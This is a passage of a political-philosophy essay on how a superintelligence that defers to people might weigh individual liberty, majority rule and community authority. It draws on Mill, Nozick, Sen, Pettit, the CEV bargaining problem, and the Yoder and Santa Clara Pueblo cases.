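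Each person would have far less say in a world state than in a village, even if the world state governed as cheaply and attentively. This point is central to *Size and Democracy* (1973), in which the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte distinguish citizens' ability to control what their government decides from the government's capacity to address the problems they care about. Small units tend to do better on control and large ones on capacity. Dahl and Tufte concluded that no single size is best for both.

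Cesare Beccaria wrote in 1764, as Spolaore recounts, that each member becomes a smaller part of the whole as a society grows. Part of the difficulty is the time it takes to hear everyone. If everyone in a village of 300 spoke for one minute, the meeting would last five hours. In a city of a million it would last nearly two years, and with eight billion people about 15,000 years.

A superintelligence could listen to all eight billion people at once and summarise what they said. There would then be enough time to hear everyone, but no one would have a larger share of the decision. Under equal voting, a person has one vote in 300 in a village of 300 voters, and one in eight billion in a vote of all humanity. Better government can't raise everyone's share, because the shares always add up to one.

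Until now, people who kept their influence by staying in a small political unit often had to accept worse courts, hospitals or engineers. If superintelligence let every unit call on the same expertise, they would give up much less, and the case for moving a decision to a larger unit would depend on whether the smaller one could control the outcome at all. A village can carry out its own vote on a school syllabus, but its vote against self-replicating probes achieves nothing if a group elsewhere launches them. On that question, its members would have more influence with one vote in eight billion that binds everyone than with one in 300 that binds only the village.

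A larger share of the vote doesn't guarantee fair treatment. A lone dissenter in a village of 300 has far more voting power than a voter in a worldwide election, but may still lose every vote. Replying in 1787 to critics who thought the United States too large and varied to be a republic, James Madison argued that a majority finds it harder to impose its will on a minority in a large community than in a small one.

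## Choices reserved to the individual

Madison relied on the size of the republic to protect people from majorities. Another protection is to deny every majority the power to make certain choices. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill described a circle around each individual that no government should cross, whether it was run by one person, a few or the many. The choices inside the circle form a protected sphere that no higher level may take from the individual.

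To define the individual's sphere of choice, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society. They include managing one's own affairs, speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time. A right to refuse a marriage proposal meets this condition, but a right to marry whomever one likes does not, because the other person may refuse. Pettit expects the list to vary with technology and culture. Keeping one's thoughts private, for instance, needed little legal protection while nobody else could read them.

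### When someone else knows better

Mill's most practical argument for the private sphere was that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so society usually gets things wrong when it interferes. Suppose a woman wants to spend her savings on opening a restaurant, and a superintelligence correctly predicts that it will close within two years and that she will wish she had kept her job. Mill's argument then gives no reason to leave the decision to her. Estlund's point about experts and bosses shows that the forecast gives nobody authority over her, but it doesn't explain what would be lost if a legitimate government used the forecast to stop her.

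Mill made another argument in the chapter of *On Liberty* on individuality. He conceded that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without choosing anything, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them. People develop judgement and self-control by using them, as they do muscles, so the woman may gain something from running the restaurant even if it fails.

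This argument holds up better than the one about knowledge, but it still depends partly on results. If the system found that she would develop further as a nurse, Mill's concern for her development would become a reason to steer her into nursing. That concern is also a reason to worry about people who hand every choice to the system, as many would probably like to.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on what others may do, not as a goal for society to promote. He argued that each person has only one life, which nobody may take over for a greater good. In one of his examples, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, yet nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on whom she should marry. On this view, the forecast about the restaurant is irrelevant because the savings are hers. She may also let the system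 run her life.

Nozick's view protects the individual most firmly, but it assumes that what belongs to her is already settled. A right to spend her savings as she pleases is of little use if machines earn most of the income and she has no savings. Nozick's view also gives nobody a duty to ensure that she has choices worth protecting.

The remaining reason to leave these choices to individuals is that running one's own life has value even when one does it badly. Joseph Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a person to a sovereign state. On this view, the restaurant owner keeps her independence even if she decides badly, just as a badly governed country does even if its neighbour would govern it better.

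The value of running one's own life is the ground that best suits a superintelligence that defers to individuals. It doesn't require a person's choices to improve her, and unlike Nozick's ground, it gives others a reason to ensure that she has real options. She may delegate decisions to the system as long as she can take them back. But people disagree about how much running one's own life is worth, and someone who prefers comfort to independence may see no value in it at all.

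Others may still help. Mill thought that anyone might seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man did not want to fall into the river. If the man knew that the bridge was dangerous but might hold, others could only warn him. A superintelligence could nearly always give a warning in time, so it would rarely need to seize anyone. The restaurant owner is more like the man who knows about the bridge, because she has heard the forecast and wants to try anyway. Officials would be stretching Mill's exception if they stopped her on the grounds that she doesn't want to go bankrupt.

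### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

People may accept both a protected sphere of individual choice and the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should too. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that the two can conflict, even when the protected choices are modest. In his examples, you should be free to have pink walls even if most people would like to see them white, and to sleep on your back or your belly as you prefer.

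His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book indecent and would rather endure it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude made to. Suppose each of them controls their own reading and society also respects whatever they agree on:

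1. Whether Prude reads is up to Prude, who would rather not. So nobody reading ranks above Prude reading.
2. Both of them prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. So Prude reading ranks above Lewd reading.
3. Whether Lewd reads is up to Lewd, who wants to. So Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading.

The ranking is circular, so every outcome has another ranked above it. If each person does as they like, Lewd gets the book, although both would rather Prude had it. Under Sen's theorem, no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can always respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people control over one private matter each, and avoid such cycles.

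A superintelligence therefore cannot always follow both "do what everyone agrees on" and "let people run their own lives". *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to people who train a chatbot by rating its answers, using the example of three possible answers about whether a political party is fascist. The theorem fits this case only loosely, because an answer sent to millions of users is hardly a private matter for the person who rated it. It applies more directly to a system that carries out choices about how people paint their own walls or which books they read.

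### Who gets the book

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. Karni calls such rights alienable in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read it himself. In Gibbard's formal version, a right lapses whenever insisting on it would backfire, so a system that knew both people's preferences would hand Prude the book at once. A deferring superintelligence should offer him the trade instead, because he might think it wrong to read an indecent book even to keep it from somebody else.

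If he accepted, someone would have to enforce the deal, because Prude would gain by leaving the book unopened and Lewd by finding another copy. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, connect the story with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. They show that cooperation can last if the parties meet repeatedly and each answers cheating with cheating. Prude and Lewd have only one book to bargain over, so the system would have to watch both of them at home, intruding on the private life the theory is meant to protect.

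Nozick's solution was to let individuals exercise their rights before the group chooses anything. Once Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, the group can't act on their shared preference for the opposite. The economist Michael Farrell, quoted in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003), made a similar point. He argued that if two situations differ only in something private to one person, a liberal would say that "there is no social choice to be made" between them. A system that worked this way would give Lewd the book without consulting the group.

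Ungureanu argues that this solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. According to Gotoh and colleagues, variants of Sen's conflict also survive when theorists define rights as moves people are free to make. This is unsurprising, since Prude and Lewd still end up with an outcome they both like less than an available alternative. Nozick's solution allows this loss as a possible result of freedom, and the two can still trade to avoid it.

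Sen preferred to discount some preferences. A person with liberal values would ask others to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with everyone else's control over their own affairs. If either Prude or Lewd withdrew his view about the other's reading, they would no longer be unanimous, the cycle would disappear and Lewd would read. To apply this, a superintelligence would have to ask people both what they want and which of their wants should count. Many would say all of them, so the system would still need a rule for discounting nosy preferences, like the one for the believer whose neighbours eat pork.

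Saari and Petron's main proposal does almost the reverse. They would let people control a private matter only if their choice doesn't go strongly against anyone else's wishes, where "strongly" means that the other person ranks at least one other option between the two being decided. They prove that this rule prevents cycles. But in Sen's example, Prude ranks another outcome between nobody reading and Lewd reading, so Lewd loses control over his own reading. Prude loses control over his for the same reason. The measure of strength also depends on how many options are on the list. Saari and Petron are right that each person in such a cycle suffers from another's choice, but their remedy gives the most power to whoever objects most to how other people live.

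The best instruction for a superintelligence that defers to people is probably to follow Nozick's order and arrange Gibbard's trades for those who ask. Someone must still decide what counts as private. Wearing a red shirt is clearly private, but smoking in a shared room is harder to classify. Farrell expected a lasting political fight between people who want to leave many decisions to individuals and people who want to leave them very few.

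### When the group wants someone harmed

Prude and Lewd want only to influence each other's reading, but Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, considers people who sincerely want others to suffer. He examines a version of CEV in which delegates, each perfectly representing one person, bargain over what the superintelligence should do. They must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that even a small group has some chance of getting its way. This rule is meant to stop a narrow majority from taking everything.

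A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser one. The heretics' delegates must act as if the fanatics' votes had a real chance of winning, so they agree to the lesser punishment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital's article on CEV in 2023. He assumes, for illustration, that 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, a lottery that makes a random person dictator gives everyone else an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for being left unharmed. If the system could invent a hell worth −10,000, the expected value would fall to about −99,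 and they would accept any certain punishment milder than that. Smarter systems can invent worse punishments, so there is no limit to what the 1% can demand.

Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build CEV. Cederborg goes further than Yudkowsky and thinks any AI that does what a group would like poses the danger, because billions of others will always outweigh one person, whom he calls Steve, even on the question of which wishes about Steve should count. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he extends the objection to AIs that add up everyone's preferences after putting them on a common scale.

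Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve agrees to let it count. Fanatics who simply hate Steve would lose their bargaining power, while people who mean well, including everyone who wants him to stop smoking, would keep theirs. The well-being exception might even let some fanatics back in, since inquisitors who burned heretics often said they were trying to save souls. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of "well-being" to exclude them, but the fanatics would be among the people who disagree about what is common sense. It would be safer to make Steve's approval the general rule and allow exceptions for emergencies, such as when he is unconscious.

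A rule about preferences that mention Steve would also miss indirect attacks. A neighbour who hated Steve could ask for a reservoir where Steve's house stands, and a superintelligence could think of many less obvious requests. Steve needs protection for his home as well as a filter on other people's motives.

### Persuasion, self-modification and created minds

Pettit counts deceiving people about an option, or manipulating how they understand it, as interference with their choice. A superintelligence might be able to determine what someone chooses without lying. Suppose the woman with the savings asks for advice, and the system correctly predicts that she will give up the restaurant if it mentions her father's bankruptcy and go ahead if it mentions her grandmother's successful bakery. Both stories are true, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one it should use.

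If the system could have led a person to the opposite choice just as easily, that is one sign that the choice is no longer hers. The system should then give her the case for each option, or let her decide beforehand what kind of advice she wants. It could also follow a rule against trying to bring about a particular choice, though she would find it hard to check whether it had complied. The rule would have to cover what the system writes for other people too. Mill accepted that neighbours could reason with a person, persuade him or entreat him, as long as they did not compel him, but he was thinking of neighbours with ordinary powers of persuasion. If each of her neighbours can ask the system for the letter most likely to change her mind, she may lose control of the decision even though nobody has forbidden her anything.

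People may also want to change themselves in ways they can't reverse. Arbital's article mentions that everyone might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. The three grounds for the protected sphere lead to different answers about irreversible changes. Mill denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, because the seller would be using his freedom to abolish it. Nozick thought a free system would allow the sale. If running one's own life is what matters, the changes hardest to defend on that ground are those that end a person's ability to do so.

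The troubling changes are those that remove the ability to reconsider, such as an edit that makes someone permanently content and unable to want anything else. Irreversibility alone isn't a sufficient test, since having a child or giving away a fortune is also hard to undo. A deferring superintelligence could insist on a reversible trial and a long wait, and ask again after the trial had worn off. If the person still wanted the change, Nozick would let her go ahead. I expect most defenders of self-rule would hesitate, because nobody could later ask her whether it had been a mistake.

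Created minds are an easier case in principle. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the lesser punishment is to create 10^15 minds for each heretic, design them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torment them. A person might also create minds on a private computer for company or amusement. If those minds can suffer, they are other people, and running them on a home computer doesn't make their treatment a private matter. Mill complained that people spoke as if a man's children were literally a part of himself, and people would be tempted to make the same mistake about minds they had designed.

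The consent of artificial minds would prove little, because a creator could design them to enjoy obeying. Nobody yet has a reliable test for which artificial minds can suffer, and checking every private computer would destroy much of the sphere reserved to individuals. But if people need the superintelligence's help to build such minds, a rule could apply when they ask for that help, without later inspection. The number of minds is also a public matter, because if each one had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could create a majority.

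### Freedom by permission

Suppose humanity votes every year to let people choose their own books, restaurants and lunches, and the superintelligence complies. People can then choose as they please, but only because the majority allows it. Pettit argues that this isn't freedom. A Roman slave with an indulgent master could do much as he liked, but he was still a slave. An employee whose boss could fire her for speaking about politics isn't free to speak just because the boss permits it at election time. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier definition of Pettit's, which says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make.

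Giving each person a vote doesn't solve this. Nozick imagined a slave whose master lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what everyone must do, and eventually counts this slave's vote too. He asked at which step the man stopped being a slave. A worldwide majority that a superintelligence deferred to would have more power over each person than any master had.

The system itself might also dominate people. Rost argues that a formal power to override it is not enough if nobody can use that power in practice. He also argues that the usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their mandates, don't address domination that comes from the gap in ability. A kind master can dominate people without wishing to interfere with them, so it is not enough to answer that a system which only defers has no such wish. Rost suggests using several systems that check each other, which would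 help only if they didn't all share the same fault.

Pettit is replying to a 2023 book by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks that the real evil is ranking below another person, not exposure to power as such. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's account Torvald could solve the problem by being entirely well-meaning and refusing to use or welcome his power, while on Pettit's own account the law has to change. Kolodny also holds that a collective body can't be anyone's superior, and that when people have equal influence over a decision, none of them is subordinate to another. But if all eight billion people had an equal vote on Nora's lunch, she still couldn't choose it herself, even though no individual would rank above her. Equal rank is therefore not enough to protect private choices.

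Kolodny and Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raise the harder objection that the people must be able to resist the government to be free from its domination, but if they have that much power, Simpson argues, they can also dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people can act as a team only through a few ready-made plans, such as voting and bringing court cases. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. He also argues that strangers who could gang up on someone don't dominate her while they are unaware of their joint power.

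Superintelligence would weaken both replies. It could tell any group what its members could do together and turn whatever they wanted into a plan with a part for each of them. A system that deferred to every collective instruction would make the people the kind of all-purpose agent that Simpson fears. Pettit's answer would work again only if the system refused certain instructions from any majority, including an order to take away a named person's restaurant.

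Even secure rights don't remove every conflict. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds that freedom in Pettit's sense is formally so similar to freedom in Sen's that a version of the same paradox applies to it. Lewd could have a secure right to read the book, and both he and Prude would still prefer that Prude read it instead.

A limit on majorities also has to allow for mistakes. If a simple vote can remove it, people again need the majority's permission to live as they choose, but if nobody can ever change it, the people who wrote it rule everyone born later. Pettit asks only for enough security that people can look each other in the eye without reason to fear the other's power to interfere. He also wants laws that apply to everyone, so a majority that wanted to close one woman's restaurant would have to close its own members' restaurants too. That deters some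 abuses, but a majority that never eats pork can ban it for everyone without giving anything up. The limit therefore has to protect particular choices, such as what people eat, as well as require equal treatment.

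## What communities may decide for their members

A ban on pork looks less oppressive in a community whose members joined knowing the rule and can leave when they like. Monasteries and strict religious towns restrict choices that people elsewhere make for themselves, and some people want to live that way. But most members are born into their community and had no part in writing its rules. When a higher authority leaves a matter to a community, the decision falls to whoever holds power there, such as the elders, the husbands or the majority at a meeting. Political theorists call the people such rules may disadvantage, including dissenters, women and children, "internal minorities".

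Subsidiarity has conflicting implications for decisions that communities make for their members. Suppose a village council decides that girls should leave school at twelve. If the state overrules the council, it takes the decision away from the village, which goes against subsidiarity. But it may also return the decision to the girls, who are at a still lower level.

### Four views of a community's authority

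In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that Kukathas's title compares society to a sea and associations to islands that set their own rules. For Kukathas, such a society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them, even if some are illiberal. Norton adds that most liberals think these freedoms are necessary for a liberal society, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are sufficient.

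Kukathas accepts that some communities, left to themselves, would arrange marriages, leave children illiterate or refuse them ordinary medical care. He thinks people care most about living by their conscience, and that they disagree so deeply about what it requires that any authority imposing liberal standards would violate someone's conscience. He also distrusts any such authority, because a state strong enough to correct every community could do more harm than any of them.

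Kukathas holds that a person is free to leave a community if nobody forces her to stay, however much she would lose by leaving. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim but think this freedom is too weak to achieve it. If a woman loses her faith at forty and has four children, no money and little schooling, she will probably stay and go on saying prayers she doesn't believe, even though nobody would stop her from leaving.

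Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He defended external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of outsiders, such as a rule against selling tribal land to non-members. He rejected internal restrictions, which limit the basic liberties of the group's own members, such as a penalty for changing religion. Kymlicka values cultures because they give people a range of meaningful options, so he can't consistently let a culture stop its members from choosing among them. Even so, he thought that when a self-governing people, such as an American Indian tribe, has an unjust rule, liberals should usually rely on persuasion and incentives and reserve force for gross abuses such as slavery.

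The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, found "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving minority cultures. Much of a culture's regulation concerns family matters such as marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. These rules mainly affect women, but the people who speak for the group are often older men. In the 1980s, the French government quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country. Okin reported that when journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women called polygamy barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in France. She also thought Kymlicka's test would miss many restrictions, because a family can keep a daughter at home to do housework without any formal rule that limits her liberty.

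Kukathas, Kymlicka and Okin mostly ask whether the group or the state should prevail. Ayelet Shachar argued in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that a single matter can be split between them. A religious court might decide who is married while a state court divides the property. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry until her husband gives her a bill of divorce, and some husbands demand money or the house in exchange. Since 1983, New York has required a spouse who sues for a civil divorce to first remove such barriers to the other's remarriage. Shachar wants members to be able to turn from one authority to the other at agreed points, so that both have a reason to treat them well. This works only for members who are willing to make that move, and a wife whose neighbours would shun her for going to a state court may accept the religious court's terms on everything.

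### The Amish children

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the best-known decision about how much authority a community has over its children's education. Three fathers from Amish congregations, which live apart from modern society, refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16, so a county court fined each father $5. The Amish accepted elementary school because children needed to be able to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success at the age when children were meant to learn farm work and prepare for adult baptism. An expert witness predicted that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community.

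The Court sided with the fathers. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave the Amish and would need the extra schooling. Chief Justice Burger called this speculative, said there was no specific evidence of members leaving, and thought that hard-working young farmers would find jobs anyway. But Justice Douglas cited a loss of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Justice White also noted testimony that many children left, and pointed out that some Amish children might want to be "nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers, or historians". He found the case close and joined the majority largely because eight years of school had already met most of the state's concern.

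Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had treated the case as a dispute between parents and the state. He thought the children had rights of their own and that a court should hear them before exempting their fathers. Frieda Yoder, aged 15, had testified that only her religion kept her out of school, so Douglas agreed to her father's exemption. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, so he would have sent their fathers' cases back for new hearings. The majority replied that the parents were the ones on trial and that nothing suggested the children disagreed with them. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend school.

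In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice Douglas was right that the Amish fathers' religious freedom couldn't settle their children's future. But his remedy, asking the children what they wanted, mainly helps a child who already disagrees with their parents and will say so. Frieda Yoder was asked in court, at her own father's trial. She might have spoken more freely in private, perhaps to an AI system that kept her answers confidential, but neither setting would reveal what she would have wanted after two years of high school.

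### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg compared adults to sovereign states, but he argued for a different kind of protection for children in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, belong only to adults, yet someone can violate them before a child grows up. Cutting off an infant's legs, for example, violates her future right to walk down the street, even though she cannot walk yet. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust, because adults must keep them safe until the child can use them. He worried that educating a child for only one way of life closes off the others for good.

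Burger's majority had already stated the main objection, that if Wisconsin made Amish children attend high school to keep their options open, it would "in large measure influence, if not determine" their religious future. A secular high school also shapes what children find normal and admirable, and might close off Amish life for some of them. Parents can't leave every option open either. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day is unlikely to become a gymnast too, and one raised in a dozen traditions may feel at home in none.

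These points refute the idea that parents should keep as many options open as possible. They are weaker objections to a minimum standard under which every child can read, knows that people live in other ways and has a trusted adult outside the community. A child who has all this can still grow up devoutly Amish, as many children who finished eighth grade did. Without it, she may never be able to consider another way of life. The standard isn't neutral, since some parents sincerely believe that knowing about other ways of life endangers the soul. It has to be defended by appeal to the child's own claim to run her life later, and some parents will reject that defence.

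Superintelligence would change the minimum education a community should have to give its children. A woman who left school at fourteen could start physics at twenty-five with a patient AI tutor, so missing lessons would do less lasting damage, although some skills, such as ballet, would still have to be learned early. But a tutor couldn't help her if she had been raised never to ask for one. Awareness of alternatives would therefore matter more than it did in 1972, when Wisconsin v. Yoder was decided, and two extra years of ordinary schooling would matter less.

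### Kept out of Santa Clara

The right to leave did not help Julia Martinez, who wanted her tribe to accept her children as members. She belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, an Indian tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man in 1941. A 1939 tribal rule admitted the children of men who married outsiders but barred the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote in tribal elections, inherit her home or claim any right to stay after her death.

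In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear Julia Martinez's complaint about her tribe's membership rule. Congress had required tribes in 1968 to give people the equal protection of their laws, but it provided a federal remedy only for people a tribe had detained. Justice Marshall reasoned that further lawsuits would undermine tribal self-government, burden poor tribes with legal costs, and require federal judges to interpret traditions they barely knew. He wrote that tribal institutions could enforce the law instead, but in Santa Clara the council that had passed the rule also held the judicial power.

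The trial judge had also left the decision to the people of Santa Clara because "they must live with the decision every day". Martinez's children also had to live with the decision, but the rule denied them a vote on it.

Skenandore (2002) defends a tribe's right to make and enforce its own laws in *Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. The United States spent much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries breaking up tribal land and sending Indian children to schools meant to erase their culture. A tribe that had survived these policies had good reason to fear another federal institution with the power to decide who belonged.

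Kymlicka's distinction is hard to apply here. A rule that stopped outside husbands from gaining control of communal land would protect the group from outsiders, but the Pueblo's rule placed the whole burden on female members and their families. The tribe could have limited the land rights of all outside spouses instead. Shachar's approach would let the Pueblo decide who was a member while another authority guaranteed that Martinez's daughter Audrey could remain in her mother's house. That would have met the family's most urgent need without asking a federal judge to decide who was a Santa Claran. But because the house stood on communal land, even this compromise would have taken some control over its land from the tribe.

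The community eventually changed the rule itself. Members voted overwhelmingly for a new policy in 2012, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), and the council repealed the old rule in December 2014. A child born since then can qualify through either parent. People born earlier with only one member parent must apply under the procedure in Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026). Applicants state on the form whether they speak Tewa and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. The council may refuse them without giving a reason, and no court may review its decision.

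Supporters of tribal autonomy can cite this as reform from within, though it came 75 years after the rule and 36 years after the Court had told the family to rely on tribal institutions. Communities can correct themselves, but the delay harms internal minorities, some of whose members die before the reform comes.

### Free communities under a thin centre

In the Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander proposes a world organized around people's freedom to leave their communities. A wizard discovers a chain of islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical feminists another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the staff room. Each community has a charter and may choose any form of government, including absolute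 monarchy. The wizard is a good stand-in for a superintelligence that defers to people because he doesn't want to rule.

He does set up a central authority, UniGov, whose army stops communities from invading each other. UniGov also stops cross-border pollution and prevents anyone from forcing unwanted media on a community. A member who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket. If her community tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the community's city. Every child must also take a class from a UniGov teacher, who describes the other communities and explains how to leave. One option is always the capital, which accepts everyone.

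Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* presents UniGov as an institution with one narrow task, protecting the right of exit. In Alexander's version, UniGov also enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing" and levies an extra tax on people who benefit from one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere with low taxes, so it sometimes charges people for leaving. Its teachers must give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", which requires someone to decide what counts as brainwashing. This gives UniGov a great deal of power over what children learn, even though it has little power over adults.

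American courts might not allow such a class. In 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for parents who wanted to withdraw their young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains that the majority relied on *Yoder* and asked whether the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the parents' religious teaching. Justice Sotomayor objected that merely exposing children to ideas does not force anyone to violate their faith. A lesson on how to leave one's community threatens parents' teaching more directly than a storybook about a wedding. If parents could withdraw their children from the lesson, the children who most need it would be the most likely to miss it.

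Alexander notes that Robert Nozick proposed something similar as a libertarian utopia. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick supposes that anyone can create a world by imagining it, and that everyone in it can leave for a world they imagine themselves. If a man imagines a world where he is emperor, his subjects leave for the same world without him. A world lasts only if its members can't imagine a better one that would keep them. In Nozick's real-world version, people may found communities far stricter than a libertarian state could be, while a central body settles disputes between communities and protects the right to leave. He admitted that children were a difficulty, since they need to learn about the alternatives and their parents may not want them to.

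Alexander doubted that exit rights would do much in practice. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and many say they would prefer Canada's policies, yet few move for political reasons. Their property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are.

### When leaving becomes easy

A superintelligence could remove many of these obstacles. It could find a new arrival somewhere to live, interpret for her until she learned the language, and teach her how to behave at a dinner party. If her brothers came looking for her, it could keep her address secret. It could also arrange a month's trial in another community, which would be much easier to accept than a permanent break.

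Some communities never let former members return. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), an adult who gives up membership, which requires the council's approval, must leave tribal land within 30 days and can never rejoin or live there again. The rule doesn't apply to members who simply move away, and a small tribe has reasons to discourage people from coming and going at will. But a way back is most useful to a person who doubts her community and isn't sure about the alternatives. Letting her return within a few years would protect her better, and the community would still know who its members were.

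Easy exit might restrain rulers less if machines do the work. Alexander expected oppressors to relent once their workers left for a better-run factory, and Nozick's emperor loses his empire because he needs subjects. A ruler who doesn't need people's labor loses little when a critic leaves and may be glad to see her go. The economist Albert Hirschman also observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the customers or parents who care most about quality leave, those who remain lose their best advocates. Exit could then rescue the individuals who leave while the communities they left grow harsher.

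A right to leave a community can't give a person her family back. Astral Codex Ten observes that groups such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews hold together by making it so hard to leave that most members won't. Much of the difficulty is losing the people who stay. A mother who believes her son has betrayed God may refuse to speak to him, and forcing her to phone him would violate her freedom of association without restoring the relationship he misses.

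But his sister may want to keep in touch and fear what the others will do to her if she does. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how such pressure can sustain itself. White neighbours agree to avoid a family they don't want in the area, and also shun any white neighbour who won't join in. Each household is only choosing its own company, but the result resembles apartheid, and some people have no practical way out.

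A rule could forbid communities to fine, evict or expel members for staying in contact with someone who had left. This would protect the sister without forcing the mother to do anything. The system could also carry private messages between the two of them. The rule wouldn't prevent informal coldness, and some people would still stay in a community they no longer believed in for their families' sake. Staying when they were free to leave wouldn't show that they consented to all its rules.

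### Too young to leave, or taught not to want to

A three-year-old cannot use the right to leave a community, and a girl who dies at six because her parents refused a blood transfusion never gets the chance to leave at eighteen. Kukathas's willingness to tolerate such refusals is therefore hard to reconcile with his reliance on exit. People can be free to leave as adults only if someone makes sure that they survive childhood, learn to read and find out that they could live elsewhere. So even a defender of nearly unlimited community authority has a reason to accept something like Feinberg's minimum.

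AI could make the last condition much harder to meet. Today, parents who want to shield their children from the outside world have to screen books, find like-minded families and accept second-rate teaching materials, and outside ideas still get in. A superintelligent tutor could teach excellent mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, and write thousands of gripping novels in which nobody leaves the faith. It could also read every message a teenager sent and have an answer ready within a minute of her first expressing doubt. The parents' fears might also be more reasonable than they are now, because the same technology could fill the outside world with media designed to capture children's attention and change their values.

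Alexander's rule against forcing media on communities protects them from outsiders, but members also need protection from their own community's use of AI. Elders should be able to ask an AI for the best sermon ever written, because everyone in the congregation hears the same argument and can discuss it. Using what one girl told her AI tutor in confidence to plan how to keep her from leaving is closer to holding her there against her will. The tutor also shouldn't lie to her if she asks whether anyone lives differently. Outsiders who want to recruit her should face the same limits.

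Some adults have never wanted to leave. Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a Malay fisherman's wife who lives as her religion and customs expect and has never considered anything else. He thinks her freedom of conscience is intact. Okin argued in a later essay that girls in strict communities often have less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn to think of themselves as dependent, so they are less able than men to leave or to imagine leaving. Both may be right about Fatima, who may be content and may also have had little chance to become anything else.

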